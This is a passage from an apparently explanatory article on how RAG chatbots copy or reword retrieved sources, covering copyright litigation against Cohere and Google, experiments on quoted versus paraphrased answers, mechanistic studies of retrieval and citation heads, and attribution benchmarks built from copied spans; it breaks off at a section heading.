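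Of the 75 examples the publishers supplied, 50 were verbatim copies of articles and 25 mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase, according to *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), an analysis of the ruling by the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim about summaries, arguing that many of them put facts into new sentences, but Judge Colleen McMahon refused on 13 November 2025.

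As Press Gazette reported, McMahon accepted that Cohere may republish the underlying facts, but found that the examples of copied text raised a factual question for a jury. The ruling lets the case continue, but McMahon did not find that Cohere had infringed copyright or assess how often its models copy. Cohere had not challenged the claims about full verbatim copies at this stage, according to the News/Media Alliance, a trade body for publishers. The ruling appears to be the latest by a court on word-for-word copying from retrieved articles.

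In a similar case before the European Union's highest court, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the court a non-binding opinion on how to decide the case. The judges have yet to rule.

Advocate General Szpunar would leave chatbots free to repeat facts, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). In his view, an answer could infringe the publisher's rights if it reused an article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needed the original, or if the chatbot had bypassed a paywall or similar barrier to reach the article.

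This test is broader than a search for matching strings. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports Szpunar's view that paraphrasing doesn't automatically make an answer lawful. A close paraphrase with very low density could still be a legal problem for Google.

The only example in the Hungarian case is a poor illustration of copying. A user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres, but the article mentioned no pool. A pool with those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres. Szpunar thought the example probably did not meet the test for infringement.

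Plaintiffs' examples probably overrepresent copying, because plaintiffs have good reason to choose copied answers over reworded ones. Experts interviewed for Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* said that news organisations must show either that chatbots use their prose and not just facts, or that AI is diluting the market for journalism.

In the Cohere case, the publishers' investigators produced the examples, and Cohere says they had to break its terms of service to do so. Complaints like this are evidence that copying occurs, but they can't establish how often, so the 50 verbatim copies among the 75 examples do not mean that Command copies in two thirds of its answers.

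The lawsuits may also change how much products copy. Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible if it had no credible and effective measures against infringing uses, which gives companies a reason to make their models reword more. If they do, older collections of answers will increasingly overstate how much current products copy.

There appears to be no representative count of copying in any current search or chat product. Such a count would need a random sample of real questions, their answers, and the retrieved text exactly as the model received it. The companies that run these products could collect all of this. Outsiders can compare answers with the cited pages, as Liu and colleagues did, but they would miss anything a model copied from a page it did not cite.

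## Experiments that make models quote more or less

Products and models that copy more also differ in other ways, so counts of copying can't isolate its effect on an answer. An experiment can isolate this effect by changing the amount of copying while keeping the question and sources the same. Researchers have varied copying through instructions, training, and software that returns only quotations.

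### One set of quotes, several wordings

In 2024, Worledge and colleagues tested their five forms of answer on 480 questions. These were real Google searches, Google searches that began with "Explain to a third-grader:", multi-step questions about facts in Wikipedia, and health questions with articles from WebMD.

For each question, GPT-4 received relevant snippets of about 1,000 characters and an instruction to answer in word-for-word quotes. It wrote ten versions, and the researchers kept the one with the fewest words outside quotation marks. Quotes made up 82% of the words in these quoted answers and averaged 14.5 words each. GPT-4 then rewrote each quoted answer as a paraphrase, as a shorter entailed answer, and as an abstractive answer with added information. For the extractive form, the researchers showed the snippets themselves, which averaged 236 words per question.

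The quoted, paraphrased and entailed answers all rest on the same quotes, which is the strength of this design. Two other systems served as comparisons. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources, and other software then looked for passages to cite. The other was Google's Gemini app with its "Double-check response" feature, as it worked in August and September 2024. Both differ from the first five systems in more than wording, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of rewording.

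Thirty-one paid annotators were timed as they rated fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3 and judged whether the citations supported each sentence. Fourteen of them returned a month later to check the citations of the two comparison systems. No annotator checked the citations for the same question in more than one form, so none could save time by remembering the sources.

### Conclusions that no source states

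An entailed answer can state a conclusion that no quote contains, as with the question about the two film directors, but the conclusion can be wrong. Another multi-step question was whether Vavan, in Iran, and Kukuyevka, in Russia, are in the same country. The entailed answer began "Yes, Vavan and Kukuyevka are not located in the same country" and then gave both locations correctly. The mistake is the word "Yes", which is also the only word with no counterpart in the sources.

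Worledge and colleagues examined quoted answers rated below the top score for usefulness. Of those answering multi-step questions, 52.5% gave the premises without the conclusion, compared with 10% or less for each of the other three question sources. The main problem with answers to the third-grader questions was style. For example, an answer about the Episcopal Church quoted the words "bicameral" and "synodical". Of the lower-rated answers to health questions, 80% were too long.

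Rewriting fixed many of these problems. When a quoted answer had less than the top rating, its paraphrase got the top rating in 65% of cases and its entailed version in 90%. Some improvement was likely anyway, because answers picked for their low ratings tend to do better when someone rates another version. But this can't explain why the entailed versions did so much better than the paraphrases.

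The study's best-known figure is harder to interpret. Worledge and colleagues report that usefulness rose by over 200% between the extractive answers and the GPT-4 answers with citations added later. On a scale from 1 to 3, an average can rise by at most 200%, and only if every extractive answer scored 1 and every GPT-4 answer scored 3. The researchers don't explain the calculation, but they may have shifted the scale to start at zero. A rise from 1.5 to 2.6, for example, is a gain of 73%, but after the shift it becomes a rise from 0.5 to 1.6, or 220%.

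The reported gain is also measured against a list of search snippets rather than a quoted answer. In the researchers' samples, 410 of 554 quoted answers (74%) had the top usefulness rating of 3. Even if all the others had the lowest rating of 1, the average would be 0.74 × 3 + 0.26 × 1 = 2.48. If the samples are representative, any other form of answer could therefore score at most 21% higher on the original scale. Most of the reported gain came from turning a page of snippets into an answer, which quotation can also do.

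### Support for reworded sentences

Citation precision, counting partial support as support, stayed between 95% and 100% across the five main systems. Citation recall, the share of fully supported sentences, fell as the answers moved further from the quotes. Worledge and colleagues call this recall measure citation coverage, which is unrelated to coverage as a measure of copied words. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's counts of failures.

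| Form of answer | Average length in words | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences fully supported | Sentences with only part of their claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90% | 3% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89% | 7% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 85% | 10% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4, cited afterwards | 34 | 3.14 | 43% | 12% |
| Gemini, 2024 | 48 | 1.00 | 17% | 9% |

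Recall was only about five percentage points lower for the entailed answers than for the quoted ones, but the kind of failure changed. Most unsupported sentences in the quoted answers had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. In the entailed answers, most had a relevant citation that supported only some of the sentence's claims, which a reader can notice only by comparing the whole sentence with the source.

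Gemini's published recall is 15.0%, slightly lower than in the table because the published figure excludes sentences that need no citation. About 70% of Gemini's sentences had no citation, so its recall mainly reflects how rarely the 2024 product cited anything.

A closer check of the quoted answers confirmed only 3 wrong citations among 1,383, all of them quotes taken out of context. One answer quoted the statement "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right" as a fact about India's constitution, but the source was an exam question that asked which of several statements were correct.

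When software added citations to GPT-4's finished answers, 34 of 193 were wrong. Two thirds of those pointed to a passage that shared keywords with the sentence but did not support it. The timing of the citation may matter here as much as the wording, since the five main systems chose their quotes before they wrote the final answer. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) compares the two approaches and is more favourable to late citation. In complex tasks that combined several documents, citing afterwards found about twice as many relevant sources, while citing during writing was more precise.

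### Copying and hallucination

If answers that quote their sources have fewer unsupported claims, making a model copy more might make it more reliable. Long and colleagues tested this idea in their work on Copy-Paste (ICLR 2026). They started with RAGTruth, where people had marked the hallucinated words, those the supplied text does not support, in six models' answers to 839 questions. Models with higher coverage and density had fewer hallucinated words.

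All six models answered the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the differences between them. Easy questions could otherwise produce such a pattern, because a model is likely to copy a sentence that contains the whole answer and unlikely to make a mistake. Differences in the models' size, training and style may explain the pattern, but six models are too few to separate these influences.

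Part of the relation is also simple arithmetic. Suppose annotators never mark a copied word as hallucinated, and mark a fixed share h of all other words. Then

share of hallucinated words = h × (1 − coverage)

Raising coverage from 0.55 to 0.84 would cut hallucinated words by almost two thirds, even if the model hallucinated at the same rate in the words it didn't copy.

A better test gives the same model the same question with different instructions. Long and colleagues did this with four models and three ways of producing answers with a lot of copying:

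- CP-Order selects relevant sentences from the text and only puts them in order.
- CP-Link also adds linking sentences of up to 15 words.
- CP-Refine has the model write an answer and revise it after feedback from a reviewer, also a model, until it copies enough.

All three increased copying, and automatic scores for support went up. For DeepSeek-V3, the average score was 72 with an ordinary instruction to stay within the text, 81 with CP-Link, 89 with CP-Refine and 91 with CP-Order. These scores can rise just because an answer shares more words with its source, so they can't show whether the answers were better supported.

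Long and colleagues also had another model compare pairs of answers for distorted facts and for false connections between separate parts of the text. CP-Order and CP-Refine beat the ordinary instruction for all four models, but CP-Link did worse than the ordinary instruction for three. For those three, CP-Link ranked lower on false connections than on distorted facts in every dataset. The likely cause is the sentences added to link the copied ones, so an answer can mislead even if nearly every word comes from the source.

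*Evaluating the tradeoff between abstractiveness and factuality in abstractive summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested summarisation models that were made to use progressively more of their own wording. Human judges generally found the summaries less factually accurate as the models copied less. Because the experiment changed the wording directly, it is better evidence of a causal effect than a comparison of different models, although it tested summaries and not answers to questions.

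### Training a model to trust its text

Long and colleagues then used such responses to train smaller models, with only 365 questions and their texts. For each question, DeepSeek-V3 wrote six responses, three with ordinary prompts and three with the copying methods. Automatic filters removed weak responses, and a model acting as judge compared the rest in pairs to pick the best. Where the correct answer was known, the researchers added it to the end of the best copying response and added wrong answers to the other copying responses.

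The training method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers. For a prompt x, let a be the preferred answer and b the rejected one. P is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability under the original model. Training reduces the loss

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(a|x) / P₀(a|x)) − log(P(b|x) / P₀(b|x)) ] )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.3, sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the original model, than the rejected one.

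The trained models reached 89% to 93% accuracy on FaithEval, whose texts contradict well-known facts, beating the best competing method for each model by 12 to 25 percentage points. However, 241 of the 365 training questions came from FaithEval. The researchers tested on the dataset's other 759 questions, but the competing methods had not trained on FaithEval. ConFiQA, another dataset of texts with false facts, contributed no training questions. There, the trained version of Llama-3-8B still scored 5 to 9 points higher than the best method that hadn't trained on ConFiQA.

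The accuracy test required a single letter, A, B, C or D, as the answer, so the model could not copy anything from the text. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the supplied text, even where the text was false. The gain therefore shows that the training made models rely more on the text, not that copying words into an answer prevents mistakes.

Long and colleagues also tested the effect of removing parts of the training. Removing the copying answers consistently lowered accuracy on ConFiQA, but removing the correct answers added at the end often lowered it almost to the level of the untrained model.

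Copying by itself can make answers worse. With CoCoLex, which steers a model towards its source text word by word, Llama-3-8B produced answers with a coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50. On FaithEval, only 17.9% of these answers contained the expected answer, compared with 34.2% when the same model had an ordinary instruction. With CoCoLex, the model copied long stretches of text, often without picking out what the question asked for.

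Copying-based training seems to help most when the text states the answer clearly. On PubMedQA biomedical questions where experts agreed at once, it raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75% to 87%. On harder questions, where experts first disagreed, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose only from 49% to 51%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell slightly.

### Systems that can only quote

In VerbatimRAG, an open-source system, a search step finds passages and a second program marks the spans that help answer the question. The user sees only those spans, with none of the model's own wording. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) applies the system to research papers on language technology and describes the result as free of hallucinations. This is true of the wording, but the exam question about India shows that a genuine quote can still give a false answer.

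Choosing the right spans is difficult. Recski and colleagues took 20 queries with five passages each and marked the useful spans by hand. They then scored each program by F1, which combines precision P, the share of selected words that the annotators had also marked, with recall R, the share of marked words that the program selected:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best program, a small model trained for this task, scored 53.6 out of 100. The best general language model scored 48.7. The task is hard partly because people can reasonably disagree about how much to quote. For one query, the annotators kept only one 92-character sentence from a passage of about 4,700 characters, but kept 1,447 of the 1,902 characters in another passage.

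*Evaluating Extraction-Based RAG* (Kunerth, 2026) tested VerbatimRAG on CLAPNQ, a set of questions with answers from Wikipedia passages. When given the right passage, VerbatimRAG scored 57.2 on Rouge-L, matching the best model trained on that dataset. But CLAPNQ's reference answers are largely copied text, so this test favours a system that quotes.

When VerbatimRAG had to find its own passages, it did slightly worse than the best system that writes its own answers. VerbatimRAG can only quote the passages it retrieves, so if the search fails, it can't fill the gap from memory as a model that writes freely can. In a comparison of individual answers, Kunerth found VerbatimRAG more faithful and concise than a strong model that wrote its own text, but less complete and less cohesive.

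### The time it takes to check an answer

The clearest advantage of quotations is that readers can check them quickly. In the 2024 experiment, readers took over 40% longer to check a sentence when a quoted answer was paraphrased, although the paraphrase was meant to contain the same information. Sentences from the GPT-4 answers with citations added later took three times as long to check as quoted ones.

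Citation errors don't explain the difference in checking time, because the time also rose among sentences that their citations fully supported. The number of citations doesn't explain it either, since Gemini gave at most one per sentence, yet its sentences took longer to check than those of the five main systems. The gap was smaller for whole answers because entailed answers were much shorter, but checking an entailed answer still took at least about as long as checking a quoted one.

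The annotators saved time partly because Worledge and colleagues told them to trust that every quotation was word for word. This was reasonable because software had matched the quotes to the sources, but readers of an ordinary chatbot answer have no such guarantee.

Highlighting the important facts can save time on checking without changing the wording. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a model highlights the facts that its answer takes from the input. In a test, 63 students each checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, and highlighting cut the average time by nearly 25%, to 47 seconds. However, *HoT* also cites evidence that misleading citations lead people to trust wrong answers, so faster checking is not always better.

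Readers need the most help with reworded answers. They can find a copied sentence with a text search, but to check the answer about Vavan and Kukuyevka, they have to compare both passages. Benchmarks made of copied answers therefore test attribution methods on the sentences that readers could most easily trace on their own.

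## What happens inside a model when it copies

The evidence so far comes from comparing the text that goes into a model with the text that comes out. With open models, researchers can also inspect the model's calculations and switch off parts of it to see what changes. Most of these studies use small models of around 7 or 8 billion parameters and answers of a few words. The studies help explain how a model copies, but they don't measure how often models copy in ordinary use.

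### Attention heads and induction heads

A language model consists of a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 1,024 of them. Each layer also has a feed-forward part, which processes every token separately.

At each token, a head turns that token's numbers into a query, q, and the numbers of every token so far into keys, k. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its token gets. The weight of token j is

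w_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q · k_i / √d)

where d is the number of entries in q and the sum runs over all tokens i so far. The weights add up to 1. The head then adds information from those tokens to the current one in proportion to their weights. A head "attends" to a token when it gives it a large weight.

Induction heads use this mechanism to continue a sequence that has occurred before. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, illustrate it with the word "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Suppose the word occurs once in the text and the model has just reached a second "w":

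1. When the model processed the first "ax", a head in an early layer attended to the token before it and stored the information that "w" came just before.
2. At the second "w", an induction head in a later layer has a query that matches tokens that came just after a "w". The first "ax" gets the most weight.
3. The head passes on the identity of that token, which makes "ax" more likely as the next token.
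4. Once the model has written "ax", the same steps lead to "wing".

The procedure depends only on which token followed which, so it works on random tokens as well as on sentences.

### Retrieval heads

To answer a question from documents, a model also has to find the right place to copy from. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a "needle in a haystack" test to look for the heads involved. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. One hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park.

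A head counts as copying a token if it gives its largest weight to a token in the hidden sentence and the model writes that same token next. If k is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and g the set that a head copied, then

retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and called every head above 0.1 a retrieval head. Only about 3% to 6% of the heads in each model met this threshold.

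Switching off retrieval heads made models invent answers, such as going to the beach. When only some were off, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. Switching off the same number of other heads did much less harm. On questions about recent news articles, switching off retrieval heads lowered a Mistral model's accuracy score (F1) by 9.2% in one test and 23.1% in another.

Retrieval heads copy by definition, because the criterion identifies them by copying. A head that attends to "physician" while the model writes "doctor" gets no credit, however much it contributed to the answer. The empirical findings are that few heads meet the criterion and that answers fail without them.

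Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*. They instead scored heads by how much attention went from the words of the question to the relevant documents, whatever the model wrote afterwards. In Llama-3.1-8B, their top 32 heads and the top 32 retrieval heads shared only 8, though two random sets of 32 would share about one. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) found a similar overlap, 5 of the top 20, between retrieval heads and heads that control how much a smaller Llama model attends to relevant text.

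Switching off Zhang and colleagues' 32 heads also hurt performance on the needle test more than switching off the 32 retrieval heads did. Finding the right passage and copying its tokens therefore seem to be partly separate processes, and a model can fail a copying test because it didn't find the right passage.

The heads that copy also change from token to token. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that about 13 heads in Llama-3.1-8B met the copying criterion at a typical step, but 238 did so at some point. Their figures suggest that a fixed list of 100 heads, about a tenth of the model's total, captures most of this activity, although they conclude that it leaves most of it out. They measure overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either set. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, the overlap can't be higher than 13 / 100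 = 0.13. The measured average was 0.124, so on average at least 12 of the 13 active heads were on the list.

### A circuit for extractive answers

A circuit is a set of model parts that together carry out a task. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) isolated a circuit for answering questions with words from a supplied text. To get answers that could not have come from memory, they first had Llama-3-70B write a passage for each of 1,000 factual questions, then replaced the true answer with a false one. One passage places Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, in Africa, so a model that answers "Africa" must have taken the word from the passage.

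They then ran the model on this prompt and on a corrupted version with an unrelated subject and answer. They copied the output of one part, such as a single head, from the corrupted run into the original run and kept every other part as it was. This shows how much that part contributes directly to the answer:

score = 1 − P(answer)

where P(answer) is the probability that the altered model still gives to the original answer. Basu and colleagues ranked the heads by this score and replaced more and more of them together. About ten heads were enough to raise the average score above 0.95, which means that the probability of the answer fell below 5%.

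Answers from memory depended on a different and larger set of parts, including more than 30 attention heads, and the feed-forward layers played a greater role. The researchers collected these answers by replacing the answer in the passage with a dash.

The circuit for answers from the text also mattered on datasets that were not used to find it. One such dataset, NQ-Swap, pairs real Google questions with passages containing altered answers. Disabling the circuit cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy on it from 84% to 12%.

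### Attribution from a single head

A few heads in the circuit attend almost only to the answer's words in the passage. Basu and colleagues turned one of them into an attribution method called AttnAttrib. For each token the model writes, AttnAttrib records the stretch of source text this head attends to most. It then ranks these stretches by attention and returns the top ones. The method needs access to the model's internals but no extra run of the model, unlike methods that remove source text and measure the effect.

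AttnAttrib beat four other methods on several sets of questions with short extractive answers. Two of those methods asked the model to name its source, one compared sentences by meaning, and one used gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each word of the source. The comparison left out a plain search for the answer's words, which would be the obvious baseline when answers are copied. Unlike such a search, AttnAttrib can choose between repeated occurrences of the answer. In one example, the answer "Russia" appeared several times in the text, and AttnAttrib picked the occurrence that supported the answer.

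The results were weaker when the answer did not repeat the source. On comparison questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that often require more than one passage, the F1 score for finding the right passages was 0.14 when the model could answer with just "yes" or "no". It rose to 0.48 when the model also had to include supporting words from the text. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust for reasoning questions if the answer includes supporting words. But those words are also copied text, which is what the head responds to. Their tests on longer answers have the same limitation, because the prompts asked for exact sentences from the source.

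Another result casts doubt on AttnAttrib as a contributive method. When the model answered from memory instead of the passage, the chosen head still attended strongly to the dash that had replaced the answer. Attention to a passage therefore does not prove that the answer came from it, and AttnAttrib would attribute the answer to a passage that did not supply it. Basu and colleagues found, however, that adding the located text to the prompt made models follow their sources more often, raising accuracy by up to 9%.

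### How a model writes a citation

If a model copied a fact and cited its source through the same internal parts, its citations would be good evidence of where the answer came from. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the parts that produce citations in Llama-3.1-8B. In one example, the document states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the model has answered the question up to the word "Kampala". It can now write an opening square bracket, to start a citation, or a full stop. The researchers ran each prompt again with an unrelated document and moved the outputs of individual parts between the two runs. They measured the effect as

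score = (D_patched − D_unrelated) / (D_relevant − D_unrelated)

where D is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. A score of 0 means that moving a part into the run with the unrelated document had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the citation.

No single head controlled the decision. Restoring one head typically recovered only 10% to 30% of the effect, although corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60%. An important early step was matching the name "Uganda" in the question to the same name in the document. Strengthening the parts involved by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers.

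Van Dort and Heuss had expected that if the citation depended on how the model had found the answer, "Kampala", the model's internal representation of that answer would be decisive. That representation was not among the main drivers of the citation. They conclude that a separate process, running alongside answering, may determine whether the model cites. This would fit the earlier experiment by Wallat and colleagues, in which Command-R+ often cited documents that merely contained the words of its answer.

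Matching names mattered so much partly because the experiment's unrelated documents were about other subjects, so a name was enough to tell them apart from the relevant ones. A document about Uganda that left out its capital would be a harder test. The answer may also have been a weak clue because the model could know the capital without reading the document.

It is not yet known whether the same parts of the model produce both the answer and its citation, because van Dort and Heuss did not map the parts that produce the answer. The two citation heads they single out, in layers 15 and 24, are not among the 14 heads that Basu and colleagues list for extractive answers in Llama-3-8B. This is only weak evidence that the processes differ, because the studies used different versions of Llama and different questions.

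### Rewording a passage

The best evidence on paraphrase comes from Feucht and colleagues, who distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which carry the meaning of a whole word. To find concept heads, they looked for heads that made a word's second token more likely while the model was still at the token before the word. These heads usually attend to the end of a word, where models tend to store its meaning. The heads that scored highest for the two kinds of copying were mostly different.

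The researchers then gave models lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms, and disabled one kind of head at a time:

| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translating words or giving synonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |

The table describes Llama-2-7B. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the results of disabling token heads in Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

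English words survived both treatments because a model can copy them by either route, so a copied answer does not show which route the model used. In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues took the output of concept heads from a prompt that translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. When they inserted it into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, the model wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had carried the word's meaning but not its wording.

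With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly. It changed "in many cases have caught myself" to "have caught myself many times" and reordered the rest. Llama-3-8B likewise rewrote a short piece of computer code with a different structure but the same purpose. Models thus seem able to paraphrase without many of the heads that matter for exact copying. But these are two individual examples, and neither required the model to find a passage and answer a question.

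In *Attributing Response to Context* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues studied a setting closer to ordinary RAG. They removed the most important sentence from the prompt and ranked heads by how much their contribution to the answer changed. The top heads were mostly in the later layers, which partly matches what Wu and colleagues found for retrieval heads. This is only weak evidence that the heads are the same, because each layer contains many heads.

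In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model rewords a source that says mosquitoes have "a pair of wings", answering that a mosquito has two. Of the words in the answer, "two" depended most on the source sentence, although it does not appear there. In another example, the words that depended most on the source were parts of copied names. Li and colleagues write that models rarely copy exactly, but they don't count how often, and their ranking of attention heads combines copied and reworded answers. Disabling their top ten heads changed the output by 2.23 on their scale, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The difference of 0.70 is slightly smaller than the spread of the random results, 0.76.

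### Combining passages

To combine two passages, a model has to find both and then connect their content. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these steps in *HeadMem*, a system that uses 16 of Llama-3.1-8B's attention heads to select 2,048 tokens from a long text for the model to read again. The heads mostly work by matching words from the question, much as induction heads do. Disabling them lowered the model's score on a mixed set of long-text questions from 82.5 to 54.4, while disabling random heads in the same layers typically left it at about 79.

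One task uses chains of five statements, such as "A = 517" followed by "B = A" and "C = B", and asks about the number. The heads find the first statement because it contains the number, but they never selected a whole chain. When Ma and colleagues added the missing statements, the score rose from 35.8 to 98.8, so the model could combine the statements almost perfectly once it had them all.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the heads miss evidence that shares no words with the question. But on NoLiMa, a test in which the question and evidence are related only by association, the same heads scored 34.8 on texts of about 8,000 tokens, while a word-matching formula scored 9.0. The heads may respond to related meanings as well as identical words, which would help with ordinary language but not with arbitrary names like B and C.

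Combining was harder with ordinary text. For HotpotQA questions, adding both supporting paragraphs raised Llama's score only from 48.8 to 63.8. Llama therefore had some difficulty besides finding the passages, but the experiment does not identify the heads that connect them. Wu and colleagues found that disabling retrieval heads clearly harmed their model when it wrote out its reasoning step by step, but not when it gave only the answer. Written reasoning repeats facts from the prompt, so a model may rely on copying heads while it works towards a conclusion that no passage contains.

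## Attribution benchmarks built from copied spans

To test an attribution method, researchers need answers whose correct sources are already recorded. These records are the gold labels, and a method's accuracy is the share of them it reproduces. Researchers have used the same two collections, QuoteSum and Verifiability-Granular, to test several methods for tracing single phrases. In both, only copied words have labels, so the scores don't measure how a method handles the rest of an answer.

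### QuoteSum

Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *SEMQA*, set out to make language models write semi-extractive answers that combine several sources and mark each quotation. They trained and tested models on QuoteSum, a set of 4,009 human-written answers to 1,376 questions. A program generated 984 of the questions from Wikipedia, and the other 392 were real Google searches. Each question comes with up to seven Wikipedia passages, usually two or three. For example, the passages for a question about who plays the Beast in *Beauty and the Beast* cover several films, two television series and a musical.

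The writers had degrees in journalism or related fields. They used a web tool that let them copy spans from passages into the answer and recorded which passage each span came from. Their instructions were to copy informative spans whenever possible, join them in their own words, and stay within 100 words. After the first batch, the researchers sent back one writer's answers because they contained too much copied text to read fluently.

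One answer in the dataset is about how much power a wind turbine produces. It opens with "One source states the", followed by a copied span that describes the power as "proportional to the cube of the wind speed". After "Other sources state", it quotes the output of household turbines and then the wind speeds at which a turbine generates power. Copied spans make up 53 of the answer's 61 words. The wind speeds are the specification of one turbine model, which the answer doesn't name, so a reader could take them for a general fact. The gold label is still correct because it only records where the words came from.

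The main strength of QuoteSum's labels is that they come from the copying tool, so they don't depend on anyone's judgement about whether a passage supports a claim. But the tool recorded nothing when a writer took a fact from a passage and put it in new words. It also recorded some trivial copying. For example, in an answer about the film *You Only Live Twice*, the word "the" alone is labelled as a quotation from passage 3.

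Schuster and colleagues had good reasons for this format. In their user study, raters assessed generated answers with marked quotations more than twice as fast per word as ordinary answers with citations. Marked quotations also allow automatic scoring by comparing strings, without a model as judge. For a question with K passages, one of their scores is

Sem-F1 = (1 / K) × Σ F1(words quoted from passage k in the model's answer, words quoted from passage k in the reference answer)

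where the sum runs over the K passages and uses the best-matching reference for each.

Facts that the model states in its own words don't add to this score. In its answer about the Beast, Google's PaLM 2 gave the year of each production without marking it as a quotation, and Schuster and colleagues list this as a lack of precision. The score can't be used for ordinary answers with citations. These limits are reasonable for a project about quoting, and Schuster and colleagues don't recommend the format for every question. They become a problem when others use QuoteSum to test attribution in general.

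### Verifiability-Granular

Phukan and colleagues, at Adobe, built Verifiability-Granular from the search-engine answers that Liu and colleagues had collected for their 2023 audit. They processed the audit's annotations in four steps:

1. A program split the source text into sentences.
2. The researchers kept a statement from an answer only if the annotations matched it to exactly one source sentence.
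3. A program compared the characters of the statement with those of the source sentence, and labelled a token as copied if all its characters matched.
4. The researchers removed spans that contained only punctuation and very common words.

The test set has 197 statements with 320 labelled spans. It is much smaller than QuoteSum's, but each question comes with an average of 69 source sentences to search, compared with 3.4 passages in QuoteSum.

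The second step removes statements that combine several sentences, and the third leaves reworded text without a label. If a source sentence is "Traffic began to use the bridge in 1932" and the answer is "Cars first crossed the bridge in 1932", the program would label "the bridge in 1932" as copied and leave "Cars first crossed" unlabeled, though a reader would most need to check those words.

The earlier answer about George Harrison's age would do even worse. If his date of birth and the album's release date were in separate sentences, the second step would remove the answer. If both dates were in one sentence, the program could label the "25" in the answer as copied from his date of birth.

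### Matching hidden states

Phukan and colleagues used both collections to test a method that relies on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model keeps for each token. They compared hidden states by cosine similarity, which for two lists u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It reaches its maximum of 1 when the two lists have the same proportions. The method works as follows:

1. Put the documents, the question and the finished answer into one prompt, run the model over it once, and keep every token's hidden state at one chosen layer.
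2. Compare each answer token with all the document tokens. If its similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold θ, count it as copied.
3. To find the source of a copied span, average the hidden states of the span's tokens.
4. Find the document tokens most similar to this average. These are the anchor tokens.
5. Try windows of different lengths around each anchor, average the hidden states in each window, and choose the window most similar to the span. The passage that contains this window is the predicted source.

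The second step is tested and scored separately. In the remaining steps, the method receives the labelled span and must identify the passage it came from or, in Verifiability-Granular, the sentence. The table shows how often this method and the others in the comparison were correct.

| Method | QuoteSum | Verifiability-Granular |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, a word-matching formula | 75.7% | 68.2% |
| GTR, which compares texts by meaning | 72.6% | 53.2% |
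| MonoT5, a model trained to rank passages | 89.2% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3.5, asked for the source | 90.2% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4, asked for the source | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| Hidden states of Llama-7B | 87.5% | 77.3% |
| Hidden states of Mistral-7B | 90.0% | 77.7% |
| Hidden states of Yi-6B | 89.2% | 77.6% |

On QuoteSum, hidden-state matching did much better than BM25 and about as well as MonoT5 and GPT-4. It scored highest of the methods on Verifiability-Granular, but four language-technology practitioners averaged 92%, so the task is far from solved. With 197 statements, a score near 78% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and the lead over BM25 is 9.5 points.

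Phukan and colleagues started from the idea that a model has an inherent awareness of which parts of a document it uses while answering. These tests can't confirm that idea, because the models whose hidden states they examined had not written the answers. People wrote the answers in QuoteSum, and the search engines of early 2023 generated the others. The scores show that a model's hidden states help to locate text the model has read, but they are not evidence of contributive attribution, which would require tracing what caused a model's own answer.

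### Marking every token as copied

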